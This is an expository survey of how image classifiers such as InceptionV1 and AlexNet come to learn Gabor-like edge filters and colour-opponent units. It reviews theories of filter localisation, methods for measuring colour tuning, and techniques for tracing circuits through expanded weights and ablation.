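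Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, studied contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of one image and different outputs for different images. Their network had one convolutional layer, followed by squaring, an average over the whole image, and a linear layer. They proved that sinusoidal filters are optimal for this network on any stationary set of images, under a version of the loss that matches the standard one when the outputs are Gaussian. The networks they trained on photographs, fractal noise and pictures of overlapping random shapes also learned sinusoidal filters.

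So training on photographs does not guarantee localised filters. Averaging over the whole image discards information about where a pattern occurred, which removes much of the advantage of a small filter. A deep classifier like InceptionV1, by contrast, keeps a coarse map of positions through its early layers.

### Sparse coding and independent components

Sparse coding adds a reason for filters to be small. Olshausen and Field's 1996 algorithm describes each image patch I as a sum of learned patterns b_i, each multiplied by an amount a_i, and minimises

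Σ_pixels (I − Σ_i a_i b_i)² + β Σ_i S(a_i)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, such as S(a) = |a|, that favours descriptions in which most amounts are zero. The algorithm finds the best amounts for a batch of patches, adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error, and repeats. Trained only on natural images, it learned oriented, localised patterns like the receptive fields of neurons in the primary visual cortex, as Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) recount in *Structuring Sparsity*.

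The penalty favours localised patterns because edges take up little of an image. A small filter barely responds to most patches but responds strongly when an edge crosses it. A wave that spans the patch sums small contributions from every part of it, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian distribution, with many middling values and few extreme ones. Torralba and Weiss confirmed this on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where the strengths of most full-image waves followed a nearly Gaussian distribution.

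Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for filters whose responses to image patches are far from Gaussian. It first whitens the patches, transforming them so that all pixels have equal variance and no covariance with one another. Every direction is then an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, so covariance does not favour any filter. ICA then finds the weights w, with length fixed at 1, that maximise the average of G(w·x), where w·x is the filter's response to a patch x and G measures departure from a Gaussian distribution. Bell and Sejnowski found in 1997 that the independent components of natural scenes are edge filters.

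A common choice of G is excess kurtosis, the average of s⁴ minus 3 for a response s with mean 0 and variance 1. It is zero for a Gaussian. A response that is zero nine times out of ten and ±√10 otherwise has an excess kurtosis of 7. A response that is always +1 or −1 has an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value. Researchers often use functions that grow more slowly, such as log cosh(s), because a few outliers can dominate the average of s⁴.

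Finding such directions takes much more data than PCA does. Ricci and colleagues studied synthetic inputs with d dimensions, only one of them non-Gaussian. They proved that the number of samples needed grows as d⁴ for FastICA, the most popular algorithm, but only as about d² for gradient descent on a specially smoothed objective. For the 147 inputs of a conv2d0 filter, d² is about 22,000 and d⁴ about 467 million. These are growth rates, so the actual requirements could be far smaller. FastICA also needs fewer samples on photographs than the worst case suggests, because photographs are strongly non-Gaussian.

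Neither method describes a classifier, because a classifier's loss doesn't reward sparse or independent responses. Yet when Ricci and colleagues compared the first-layer filters of AlexNet with the independent components of 100,000 ImageNet patches, both sets were localised and oriented. In three classifiers, the excess kurtosis of the first layer's responses also rose sharply when the Gabors formed during training. Training may push filters towards non-Gaussian responses, or it may produce localised filters for some other reason, in which case their responses to photographs would become non-Gaussian anyway.

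### Localisation without a reward for sparsity

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, tested whether ordinary supervised training can localise filters. They made two classes of synthetic 28×28 images that differed only in the distance over which pixels resembled each other. They drew smooth random images from a Gaussian distribution and pushed every pixel value towards one of two extremes, which created sharp edges. Each of the network's 100 hidden units received all 784 pixels, so the design did not restrict any unit to a small region.

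After training, the network classified more than 98 per cent of images correctly. About half its units became localised, and the rest developed oscillating patterns. Ingrosso and Goldt then trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same covariance. Its accuracy was slightly lower, and no unit became localised. This is the clearest evidence that localisation depends on statistics beyond covariance, because everything else stayed the same.

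The inverse participation ratio, Σw⁴ / (Σw²)², measures how localised a first-layer filter is. It equals 1 when only one weight is nonzero and 1/D when all D weights have the same magnitude. For a 7×7 grid of weights, it ranges from about 0.02 to 1, and a sinusoid that fills the patch has a value of about 0.03.

The result is also relevant to convolutional networks, whose filters are small by design. In a one-dimensional version of the task, Ingrosso and Goldt trained convolutional filters between 9 and 59 pixels wide and found much the same localised shape at every width, so the edge of the filter did not limit the pattern. In a simplified model with one unit, they traced the effect to the fourth-order cumulant, the part of the relationships among four pixels that covariance doesn't explain. When they removed that term from the equation for the weights, the unit no longer localised.

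*Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) explains how filters become localised. Early in training, the growth of each weight depends on how strongly its pixel and the surrounding pixels already contribute to the response. For some images, growth is more than proportional to this contribution, so a region with a slight initial lead grows faster than the rest until it holds nearly all the weight. For others, growth is less than proportional, so the differences even out and the filter becomes a wave. The outcome depends mainly on the excess kurtosis of single pixel values, which must be clearly negative for the filter to localise. The paper's equation predicted the exact position of the final peak in 26 of 28 runs.

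This account conflicts with the idea that networks simply do what ICA does. ICA found localised filters on data whose pixels had an excess kurtosis of 7.66, while the theory and simulations of Lufkin and colleagues give sinusoidal filters for clearly positive values. They also trained a unit on data for which its response had infinite kurtosis, and it still became a sinusoid. High kurtosis in a filter's response is therefore a poor explanation of why the filter is localised. Response kurtosis rose in the ImageNet classifiers but fell as Ingrosso and Goldt's units localised on synthetic data, presumably because a small filter over two-valued pixels mostly gives one of two extreme responses.

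Of the theories of localisation, this one comes closest to describing a supervised classifier, since its networks learn from labels by gradient descent and training does not reward sparsity. But the networks have two layers and the images are artificial. Lufkin and colleagues also state that their filters show no selectivity for orientation or phase, so the theory explains why filters become localised but not why they become oriented.

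### Invariance to shifts

A classifier should give the same answer when a cat moves a few pixels to the left. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) prove in *Harmonics of Learning* that for certain networks this requirement alone determines the weights, whatever the images look like.

A short argument covers a ring of d pixels and one unit that outputs the size of w·x, where the weights w are complex numbers. Shifting the image by one pixel has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way. If shifting the image never changes the output, the shifted weights must equal the originals multiplied by a number of size 1, which rotates every weight by the same angle. Each weight is therefore its neighbour rotated by that angle. After d steps round the ring, the rotations must add up to a whole number of turns, so the weights form a sinusoid. The theorem extends to other groups of transformations,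 and networks trained for invariance to rotation learn circular versions of the same waves.

The proof does not depend on how the network was trained, so in principle it could apply to both supervised and unsupervised learning. Real classifiers meet its conditions only loosely, because their weights are real numbers and photographs do not wrap around at the edges. Marchetti and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory does not cover localised waves such as Gabors. Perhaps filters become localised because early layers only need to tolerate small shifts. The pooling step after conv2d0 takes the maximum over three neighbouring positions, so invariance over a few pixels might favour a wave only a few pixels wide. This is a guess, and proving it would require a version of the theorem for local shifts.

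### Gradients in supervised training

Another line of work starts from the trained classifier. For each patch of an image, one can calculate how much the network's output would change with a small change to each pixel. This list of numbers is the gradient, ∇f. Multiplying every pair of its entries gives a matrix, the outer product, that records which pixels matter together. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that the average of these matrices determines what a layer learns. Beaglehole and colleagues extended the claim to convolutional networks:

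WᵀW ∝ Σ ∇f ∇fᵀ

W is the matrix with one filter in each row, and the sum runs over patches and images. The filters as a group emphasise the pixel patterns that most change the output. The correlation between the two sides of the relation exceeded 0.9 in every layer of AlexNet and of one VGG network, both trained on ImageNet, and it was lower before training. Beaglehole and colleagues proved the relation only for a single step of gradient descent from zero weights.

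The formula is somewhat circular as an explanation. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a patch is Wᵀ times the gradient with respect to the filters' outputs, so W appears on both sides. A strong correlation shows that later layers rely on the filters in a balanced way, but it does not explain why those filters detect edges.

A second experiment is a fairly good answer to this objection, because it produced edge detection from images and labels without a neural network. Beaglehole and colleagues used a kernel machine, which classifies an image by its similarity to the training images and has no filters. They trained it, computed the average gradient matrix, used that matrix to reweight the pixels in every patch, and trained it again. On photographs of house numbers, the main eigenvectors of the matrix came to resemble edge detectors, and they also picked out edges in ImageNet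 photographs.

This is the only one of the six accounts with direct evidence from full-sized supervised classifiers, but it does not explain why single units are recognisable, which is what matters most for a catalogue. Rotating the whole set of filters, by replacing W with QW for any rotation Q, leaves WᵀW unchanged, so the same matrix is compatible with a layer of clean Gabors and with a layer in which every filter is a mixture of several. The ReLU is a reasonable candidate for the missing explanation, because it acts on each unit separately and so gives a different result after a rotation.

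### Gaussian derivatives from scale-space axioms

Scale-space theory instead uses axioms to derive the filters a vision system ought to have. The axioms require, among other things, that the first layer treat all positions alike and that moving to a coarser scale never create new detail. Lindeberg and colleagues explain that earlier derivations from such axioms lead to the Gaussian blur and its derivatives. The first derivative across an edge is −(x/σ²) exp(−x²/2σ²), up to a constant, and has one dark side and one bright side. The second has a central stripe with a flank on either side, and each further derivative adds another stripe.

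When a Gabor's wavelength is long compared with its envelope, sin(2πx/λ) is close to 2πx/λ, so a Gabor with φ = π/2 closely resembles the first derivative of a Gaussian. Even at realistic settings, a first derivative with a scale of 1.08 pixels reproduces about 97 per cent of the variation in the φ = π/2 row given earlier. With seven pixels and some noise, it would be hard to tell which formula a learned filter follows.

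The two formulas differ more in filters with several stripes. A Gabor can have any number of stripes under an envelope of a given width, while the number in a derivative depends on its order. Derivatives also sum to zero, so they don't respond to uniform brightness, whereas the weights in the φ = 0 row add up to about 0.2. Larger filters such as AlexNet's are better for comparing the two formulas, provided both have the same number of adjustable parameters.

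Lindeberg and colleagues found that ConvNeXt, a supervised classifier, loses little accuracy when idealised filters of this kind replace its learned ones. Gaussian derivatives therefore describe the learned filters well, but this does not show that the axioms caused them. Gradient descent does not use the axioms, so an explanation would still have to show why training leads to filters that satisfy them.

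### Networks that fail to learn Gabors

An explanation of Gabor filters should also account for when they do not form. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* reports patches of opposed colours instead of oriented filters in networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 pixels wide, under all four learning rules it compares. But it describes the filters of its untrained network in the same way, so the colour patches may owe little to training. Oriented features can also form on images this small, since the kernel machines of Beaglehole and colleagues produced eigenvectors resembling Gabors at several angles on the same photographs.

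A more informative failure comes from AlexNet, the standard example of a network with clear Gabors. Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues trained it on ImageNet without labels in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018). They repeatedly clustered the images by the network's own outputs, then trained the network to predict each image's cluster. Most of the resulting first-layer filters captured only colour. Edge detectors appeared when they first passed the images through Sobel filters, which remove colour and measure changes in brightness, but that step builds in some of the edge detection by hand.

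The photographs and basic architecture were the same as the supervised AlexNet's, so natural image statistics and filter size are not enough to produce Gabors. The training target also matters, and the gradient account suggests why. If the early clusters grouped images by colour, then colour changed the output most, and training would have put little pressure on the first layer to learn anything else. Colour is much less useful for predicting ImageNet's labels, since two breeds of dog can have the same colour but differently shaped ears.

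## Measuring colour tuning in early units

A Gabor formula fitted to a filter does not describe its colour. Colour-contrast units are the other main family in conv2d0, and the catalogue lists colour units in all five layers. To decide whether a unit is a colour unit, a cataloguer has to separate its response to colour from its response to brightness. Feature visualisations are unreliable for this because they may contain colours that barely affect the unit.

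### Splitting a first-layer filter into brightness and colour

Each position in a conv2d0 filter has three weights, R, G and B, one for each colour channel. Three new numbers describe the same weights as a brightness part and two colour parts:

- brightness = (R + G + B) / √3
- red–green = (R − G) / √2
- yellow–blue = (R + G − 2B) / √6

A grey pixel has equal amounts of red, green and blue, so it has no effect through either colour part. The divisors make the squares of the new numbers add up to the same total as the squares of the weights, so one can state what share of a filter lies in each part. Here is a filter two pixels wide:

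| Pixel | R | G | B | Brightness | Red–green | Yellow–blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 2.45 |
| Right | −3 | −1 | 1 | −1.73 | −1.41 | −2.45 |

The squared weights at each pixel add up to 11, with 3 from brightness, 2 from red–green and 6 from yellow–blue. Colour therefore makes up 8/11 of the filter, or 73 per cent. Subtracting the average weight at each pixel removes the brightness part and leaves (2, 0, −2) on the left and (−2, 0, 2) on the right, which is a change from orange to its complement, azure. For a full conv2d0 filter, the squared weights are summed over 49 positions. Drawing the three parts as separate pictures is helpful because a filter can combine a brightness edge with a colour change in a different place.

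The 73 per cent share is only slightly above that of a filter of independent random weights, which has on average a third of its total in each part and so is 67 per cent colour. The high colour share of random filters may be why *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* describes patches of opposed colours in a network with no training. The share can also exaggerate the role of colour in responses to photographs, where brightness usually varies more. Suppose the difference between the two pixels had ten times as much variance in brightness as along each colour axis, and the three varied independently. Brightness would then cause 30/38, or 79 per cent, of the variation in this filter's response.

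### Hue tuning curves and greyscale controls

From conv2d1 onwards, a unit's weights no longer apply to colours, so one has to measure its response to coloured images. A hue tuning curve plots that response around the colour wheel, usually for images filled with a single saturated colour. Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk (2017), in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, used 100 such images, and Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, used one for each of 360 degrees of hue. Three sets of weights at a single pixel show what such a curve can and cannot reveal:

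| Colour | Weights (3, 1, −1) | Colour part only (2, 0, −2) | Brightness only (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Yellow | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Green | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cyan | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Blue | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Magenta | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The weights in the last column measure only brightness, but their curve peaks at yellow, cyan and magenta because those colours have two channels at full strength and the others have only one. Subtracting the response to a grey of the same average brightness from the response to each colour corrects for this. It turns the first column into the second, and the last into zeros. The subtraction isn't exact after a ReLU, but a large difference still shows that colour affects the unit's response.

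The choice of test colours also affects which hue a unit seems to prefer. A weighted sum of the three channels is always highest at one of these six colours, or equally high at two of them and every hue between. A first-layer unit may therefore appear to prefer yellow, as the first column does, although its colour part is centred on orange. Harris and colleagues observed the same alignment with the six colours in networks with random weights.

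A second control is to run each photograph through the network in colour and in greyscale and compare the responses. The method of conversion to grey affects the result. For example, an edge from orange to azure gives the two-pixel filter a response of 4 in colour. Replacing each pixel by the average of its channels makes the two sides identical, so the response is zero. The usual conversion weights red, green and blue by 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114, which leaves the orange side slightly brighter and gives a response of 0.56.

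Uniform colours are a poor test for units that respond to a colour only when it appears in a particular shape. Engilberge and colleagues found some units that responded to colour in photographs but to none of their 100 uniform images. *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks* (Flachot, 2022) summarises a study that instead tested each unit with its preferred shape. The experimenters found the training-image patch that activated the unit most strongly, divided it into segments by colour, and changed the hue of one segment at a time while keeping the pattern of light and dark.

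### Single and double opponency

A colour-opponent unit is excited by one colour and inhibited by another. If it has the same preference across its whole receptive field, it is single-opponent. A double-opponent unit responds strongly to a colour pattern, such as an edge, and weakly or not at all to a uniform colour. Two-pixel filters with no brightness part show the difference:

| Filter (left pixel, right pixel) | Uniform orange | Orange on the left, azure on the right |
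|---|---|---|
| Single-opponent: (2, 0, −2), (2, 0, −2) | 4 | 0 |
| Double-opponent: (2, 0, −2), (−2, 0, 2) | 0 | 4 |

By this definition, the catalogue's colour-contrast units are double-opponent, at least approximately.

Harris and colleagues use two tests that they can run automatically on every unit. They take a unit's response to a black image as its baseline. If some uniform colours raise the response above the baseline and others lower it, the unit is opponent to hue. If some greyscale gratings raise the response and others lower it, the unit is spatially opponent. A unit that passes both tests counts as double-opponent. The double-opponent filter in the table would fail both, because neither uniform colours nor greys change its response. As Flachot points out, these tests contain no colour contrast. They also count any change in response, however small. A unit with weights of (3,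 1, −1) therefore counts as opponent only because blue lowers its response by 1, while a unit with weights of (3, 1, 0) does not count, although it is almost as selective for red.

The study in Flachot's thesis used recoloured patches and found many double-opponent units in the first layer of AlexNet and the fourth layer of two VGG networks. Units in the first VGG layer, whose filters are only three pixels wide, were mostly single-opponent. Flachot suggests that double opponency depends on receptive field size, with a threshold of about 10 pixels. The colour-contrast units in conv2d0 are only 7 pixels wide, so the threshold is probably not sharp.

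### Colour selectivity indices

An index reduces these comparisons to one number per unit, so researchers can count the colour units in whole layers. Engilberge and colleagues subtracted a unit's average response to greyscale photographs from its average response to the colour originals. They counted a unit as colour-sensitive if the difference, in either direction, exceeded two standard deviations of the differences in its layer. In VGG-19, about 7.1 per cent of the units in each layer met this criterion.

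This proportion is steady in large part because of the threshold. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 5 per cent of values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, and no distribution centred on zero can have more than a quarter of its values that far from it. A layer in which half the units depended heavily on colour therefore could not have scored 50 per cent. Averaging across photographs can also hide a unit's sensitivity to colour if colour raises its response to some photographs and lowers it to others.

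In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) averaged up to 100 of the image crops that excited a unit most, giving more weight to stronger responses. They then found the direction in which the colours of this average image varied most. Their index of colour tuning is the angle between that direction and the brightness axis, divided by 90 degrees. It is 0 for an image in shades of grey and 1 for one that varies only in colour. If the colours varied along (3, 1, −1), the angle would be 58.5 degrees and the index 0.65.

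In the classifier VGG-M, 40 per cent of first-layer units, 30 per cent of second-layer units and about 20 per cent of deeper units were colour-selective by this measure. Averaging crops with different colours produces grey, so the index suits units that prefer one fixed arrangement of colours. A unit that responded equally to orange beside azure and azure beside orange would get a low score. Some of the drop in selective units after the first layer could therefore come from units that respond to both arrangements.

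A third measure uses the weights directly. In *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network*, Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2018) calculated each first-layer filter's preferred direction in colour space and counted it as a colour filter if that direction lay within 45 degrees of the plane of pure colours. Roughly half of AlexNet's filters met this condition, compared with 71 per cent expected for random directions, so training had moved filters towards brightness. Training had also separated the filters into two groups, one mostly sensitive to colour and the other mostly to brightness. This separation is better evidence for a colour family than the proportion alone.

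| Index | Colour-tuned units | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Colour minus greyscale response | 7.1% of each layer (VGG-19) | The threshold largely fixes the proportion |
| Angle of the average image | 40%, 30%, then about 20% (VGG-M) | Misses units that accept several colours |
| Angle of the weights | About half of the first layer (AlexNet) | Works only in the first layer |

A catalogue should report each unit's index value with its hue curve, and should compare totals only when they come from the same index.

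### Colour units from conv2d0 to mixed3a

The colour-contrast units of conv2d1 depend less on exact position than those of conv2d0. To check this, one can slide a colour edge across the receptive field one pixel at a time, then swap its two colours. A conv2d0 unit should respond only at a few positions and to one order of the colours, while a more invariant unit should keep responding as the edge moves and after the colours are swapped.

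For the colour centre-surround units of conv2d2, a disc of one colour on a background of another is a better stimulus than an edge. The disc should excite the unit more than a uniform field of either colour does, and swapping the two colours should reduce the response. Varying the disc's diameter then gives the size of the unit's centre.

Many colour units in mixed3a compare a colour with its absence instead of with its complement. The two kinds can be distinguished by their responses to three edges: blue beside yellow, blue beside grey, and grey beside yellow. A filter that compares blue with yellow, using weights (−1, −1, 2) on the left and (1, 1, −2) on the right, gives responses of 4, 2 and 2, so replacing either colour with grey halves its response. A unit that compares blue with the absence of colour should respond at least as strongly to blue beside grey as to blue beside yellow.

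The catalogue traces the circuit of a black-and-white detector. Its weights from colour detectors are mostly negative, so it roughly computes NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...). A single weighted sum can do this. In an invented example, the unit has a bias of 1 and weights of −1, −0.8 and −0.9 from orange, green and blue detectors.

| Image patch | Orange | Green | Blue | Sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
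| Grey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Faint orange | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Strong orange | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Several faint colours | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |

Any one strong colour switches the unit off, as the OR requires. The last row departs from strict logic because the effects of the three faint colours add up, although none of them could switch the unit off alone. The sum also needs a positive term, because the inputs come from ReLUs and are never negative. With only negative weights and no positive bias, the unit would never respond.

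A unit wired exactly like this would respond as strongly to a blank grey wall as to a black-and-white portrait. Positive weights from brightness edges would make it respond more strongly to the portrait, so a cataloguer should check the few positive inputs too. The unit's receptive field is at most 59 pixels wide, so its response at one position can't distinguish a greyscale photograph from a colourless part of a colour one. Later layers could distinguish them by combining its responses across the image.

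### Colour and greyscale filters on AlexNet's two processors

When Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced AlexNet, they noticed that its colour and brightness filters were separated into its two branches, but one trained network isn't enough to tell whether this was a coincidence. Flachot and Gegenfurtner therefore trained 34 more copies, which differed slightly because of random steps in the training, and analysed them along with the published one. In 32 of the 35 networks, colour and brightness filters were more separated than expected by chance, and in many the separation was almost complete.

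The separation had little effect on performance. More separated networks tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.41), but accuracy varied by less than 0.5 per cent across all 35 networks. InceptionV1 has no such division in its first three layers, so the result doesn't predict where its colour units should be. But it strengthens the case for treating colour and brightness filters as separate families, since the same split formed repeatedly.

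### How a narrow layer changes opponency

Harris and colleagues tested whether the width of an early layer affects which kinds of colour units form. Their network starts with two convolutional layers, the second of which has 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 units. Up to four more convolutional layers follow, then a small classifier. They trained ten copies of each combination of width and depth on CIFAR-10, for a total of 300 networks.

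As the second layer became narrower, the share of hue-opponent units rose towards 100 per cent in that layer and fell in the next. Most hue-opponent units were also spatially opponent. Units in narrow layers mostly opposed whole colour channels, above all green against magenta, while wide layers in shallow networks had more units tuned to intermediate hues such as orange-red. A plausible reason is that a layer with few outputs has to pass on all the colour information later layers need, and opposed channels carry it compactly.

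Networks with random weights never showed opponency, which Harris and colleagues take as proof that all opponency is learned. The test may have guaranteed this result. If the biases started at zero, as is common, every unit's response to the black baseline image was zero, and the ReLU prevented any colour from lowering it. A second control, which used random weights with the same mean and variance as those of trained filters, is more convincing. It produced some opponent units, but not the pattern across layers seen in trained networks.

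The effect was much weaker on ImageNet. Opponency rose only in the narrowest layers, though the networks classified poorly, with accuracies between 5 and 20 per cent. Even the narrowest full layer of InceptionV1 has 64 units, twice as many as the widest layer in the experiment, so layer width probably has little influence on InceptionV1's colour units. The experiment is more relevant to models of the retina, where the optic nerve is a real bottleneck.

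### What colour contributes to accuracy

Rafegas and colleagues tested VGG-M on a subset of ImageNet and found that its first choice was wrong for 27.50 per cent of colour images and 51.12 per cent of the same images in greyscale. The network had been trained on colour photographs, so the increase reflects both the loss of colour information and the network's unfamiliarity with greyscale images.

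Training a separate network on greyscale images removes that difficulty. When Harris and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, colour networks were still generally more accurate, and the advantage was greatest for the shallowest ones. A deeper network can presumably make up for some of the missing colour by detecting more elaborate shapes and textures. Colour is far from essential, though, since the networks that Caron and colleagues trained without it still outperformed earlier unsupervised methods on ImageNet.

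Changing an object's colour can reduce accuracy more than removing it. In the experiments with recoloured segments, accuracy was lowest when the hue was about 90 degrees from the original, and lower than for greyscale versions of the same images. A greyscale banana and a green-blue one both have the right shape, but the green-blue colour is also evidence for another class. In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023) propose layers that share shape features across the colour spectrum, so that a network need not learn the same shape separately in every hue. They prefer this to discarding colour, which makes classes harder to tell apart.

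None of these experiments measures what the colour units themselves contribute, because changing an image's colours affects every unit that uses colour. A more direct test would fix the colour-contrast units of conv2d0 at their average responses and measure the loss of accuracy, then do the same with an equal number of Gabor filters.

### Image statistics or the task

Flachot and Gegenfurtner found that AlexNet's colour filters tend to lie along two axes that match the principal components of the colours in the training photographs. Values along principal components are uncorrelated, so filters aligned with them do not duplicate information. But the preferred directions are widely spread, and the two axes are visible only in the pooled filters of all 35 networks.

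To test how training images affect colour tuning, Harris and colleagues rotated every hue in CIFAR-10 by 90 degrees before training. The group of units that had preferred orange-red now preferred green, exactly 90 degrees away. The labels and shapes were unchanged, so this preference must have come from the colours of the photographs. The larger groups, which had preferred green and magenta, moved only to the nearest of the six corner colours. Their preference depends partly on how the image file represents colour. Networks trained on images in CIELAB, a format with one channel for lightness and two for opposed colours, favoured green and blue instead.

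The effect of the task is harder to separate from that of the images. Networks trained to read house numbers had fewer colour-opponent units than those trained on CIFAR-10, as expected if colour rarely helps to identify a digit. But the colours in the two sets of images also differ. Randomly shuffling the red, green and blue channels in each image removed most colour opponency but left spatial opponency in place. Harris and colleagues conclude that colour-opponent units form because colour consistently helps to identify a class. However, shuffling also makes the three channels statistically interchangeable, which by itself would remove any reason to prefer one colour axis over another.

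In a network trained with DeepCluster, the clustering method of Caron and colleagues, most first-layer filters captured only colour, compared with about half in a supervised AlexNet trained on the same photographs. The training target can therefore change the share of first-layer filters that capture only colour, even when the images stay the same.

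## Tracing how each layer builds its features from the last

Tuning curves and colour indices describe what a unit responds to, and the unit's incoming weights can explain how the network computes that response. Olah and colleagues call a group of units and the weights between them a circuit. They argue that someone who knows what the earlier units detect can often read a meaningful algorithm from the weights.

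### From a chosen unit to a tested hypothesis

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, describe tools for reading weights beyond the first layer. Combined with the tests that Olah and colleagues propose, these tools give a procedure with six steps:

1. Choose a unit, preferably one whose inputs already have well-tested descriptions.
2. Rank its inputs by the L2 norm of their weights.
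3. For each of the strongest inputs, draw the weights by position, with one colour for excitation and another for inhibition. Put the input's feature visualisation next to the grid.
4. If a 1×1 bottleneck lies between the layers, multiply the weights on either side of it to get expanded weights. In the mixed layers, do this before ranking, because the larger filters take in bottleneck channels instead of the previous layer's units.
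5. State a hypothesis about the computation that predicts the unit's response to new images.
6. Test the hypothesis by ablation, which means switching off chosen inputs or weights and measuring the change, or by rebuilding the circuit by hand.

Ranking inputs by the L2 norm of their weights gives only a rough first list. An input with a single weight of 3 and an input with nine weights of 1 both have an L2 norm of 3. If both inputs have a response of 1 at every position, the first adds 3 to the sum and the second adds 9. The norm also does not measure how often an input is active, so an input that rarely responds can rank highly even though it adds nothing to the sum for most images.

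When a unit has hundreds of inputs, *Visualizing Weights* recommends non-negative matrix factorisation, which summarises the weights as a few groups of inputs with similar spatial patterns. Two or three groups often account for most of the weights. But one group can mix inputs that detect unrelated things, and because each unit gets its own groups, it is hard to combine circuits into a larger picture.

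Ablation shows whether a unit needs a particular input, while rebuilding shows whether the hypothesized inputs are enough. Olah's slides describe an ablation in a deeper layer, where removing a detector of right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right. This is better evidence than a general loss of accuracy, which would show only that the unit was useful for something.

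### Expanded weights

The 5×5 branch of mixed3b first reduces the 256 units of mixed3a to 32 channels. So much information passes through these channels that they are often polysemantic, and *Visualizing Weights* recommends skipping over them. The expanded weight from unit i of mixed3a, at position (x, y) in the 5×5 grid, is

E(x, y, i) = Σ_b F(x, y, b) · B(b, i)

where B(b, i) is the weight from unit i to bottleneck channel b, and F(x, y, b) is the weight from that channel to the chosen unit. Suppose an early curve detector connects to two bottleneck channels with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and the 5×5 filter gives those channels weights of 2 and 1 at one position. The expanded weight there is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. Repeating this for every input and position gives 256 × 25 = 6,400 expanded weights for each unit in the branch.

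The same multiplication can extend across whole layers. For example, unit 208 of mixed3b combines several black-and-white detectors from mixed3a. Its expanded weights from conv2d2 show that the combination detects the absence of colour in the centre of the receptive field.

The software calculates expanded weights as gradients. In a network with only weighted sums, the gradient of a later unit's response with respect to an earlier unit's response is exactly the product of the weights along each route between them, summed over all routes. *Visualizing Weights* therefore ignores each non-linear operation or replaces it with the closest linear one, then takes the gradient. For units that follow max pooling and a 1×1 filter, the catalogue shows the same weight at every position in the pooling window.

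Expanded weights across several layers often form smooth shapes that resemble drawings of electron orbitals. *Visualizing Weights* suggests that these shapes reflect rich spatial structure but does not interpret them. Some of the smoothness could come from the calculation, since each expanded weight adds up many overlapping paths through the layers. Expanding the weights of an untrained network in the same way would show how much of the structure comes from training.

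### Complex Gabor units in conv2d1

Each conv2d1 unit has a 1×1 filter, so it has one weight for each of the 64 conv2d0 units and no spatial arrangement to interpret. A complex Gabor unit has positive weights from several Gabor filters with similar orientations, including pairs of filters with opposite signs.

The simplest demonstration uses stripes that match the filters' wavelength. If the stripes shift by s degrees, where 360° is one full cycle, a Gabor filter with phase φ outputs max(0, cos(s − φ)) after its ReLU. The table shows four filters with equally spaced phases.

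| Shift s | φ = 0° | φ = 90° | φ = 180° | φ = 270° | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 22.5° | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 1.31 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 135° | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 270° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each filter's response varies between 0 and 1, but the sum, |cos s| + |sin s|, stays between 1 and √2 (about 1.41) because its square is 1 + |sin 2s|. A single pair of opposite filters would not be enough, because its sum, |cos s|, drops to zero a quarter of a cycle from each peak. The second pair's sum, |sin s|, is largest at those points.

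The max pooling between the two layers also helps, because it takes the largest response from neighbouring positions two pixels apart. For vertical stripes with the 5.66-pixel wavelength used earlier, pooling alone would keep a single filter's response at about 0.44 or higher.

Pooling helps much less when a single edge swaps its dark and light sides. If an edge lies at the centre of the earlier row of seven weights with φ = π/2, with brightness 0 on the left and 1 on the right, the response is 0.81 + 0.53 − 0.07 = 1.27. If the left side is bright instead, the response never exceeds 0.07, wherever the edge falls. The filter with opposite signs gives 1.27 for this reversed edge, so a unit that adds the two filters' positive responses responds equally to both edges.

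Actual weights are less regular than this, and InceptionV1's Gabor filters are untidy, so a complex Gabor unit's response should vary more than the last column of the table shows. Repeating the sliding-edge test used for colour units, this time with a light–dark edge, would measure the variation as the difference between the lowest and highest responses. Ablating the inputs of one sign should remove most of the response to one kind of edge and leave the response to the other intact.

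### Lines, corners and tiny curves in conv2d2

The 3×3 filters of conv2d2 can combine edge segments at different positions. A line unit has positive weights from Gabor units of one orientation at several positions along a line. For a tiny curve unit, the preferred orientation changes from one position to the next. According to the catalogue, the separate Gabor segments are visible in the units' feature visualisations.

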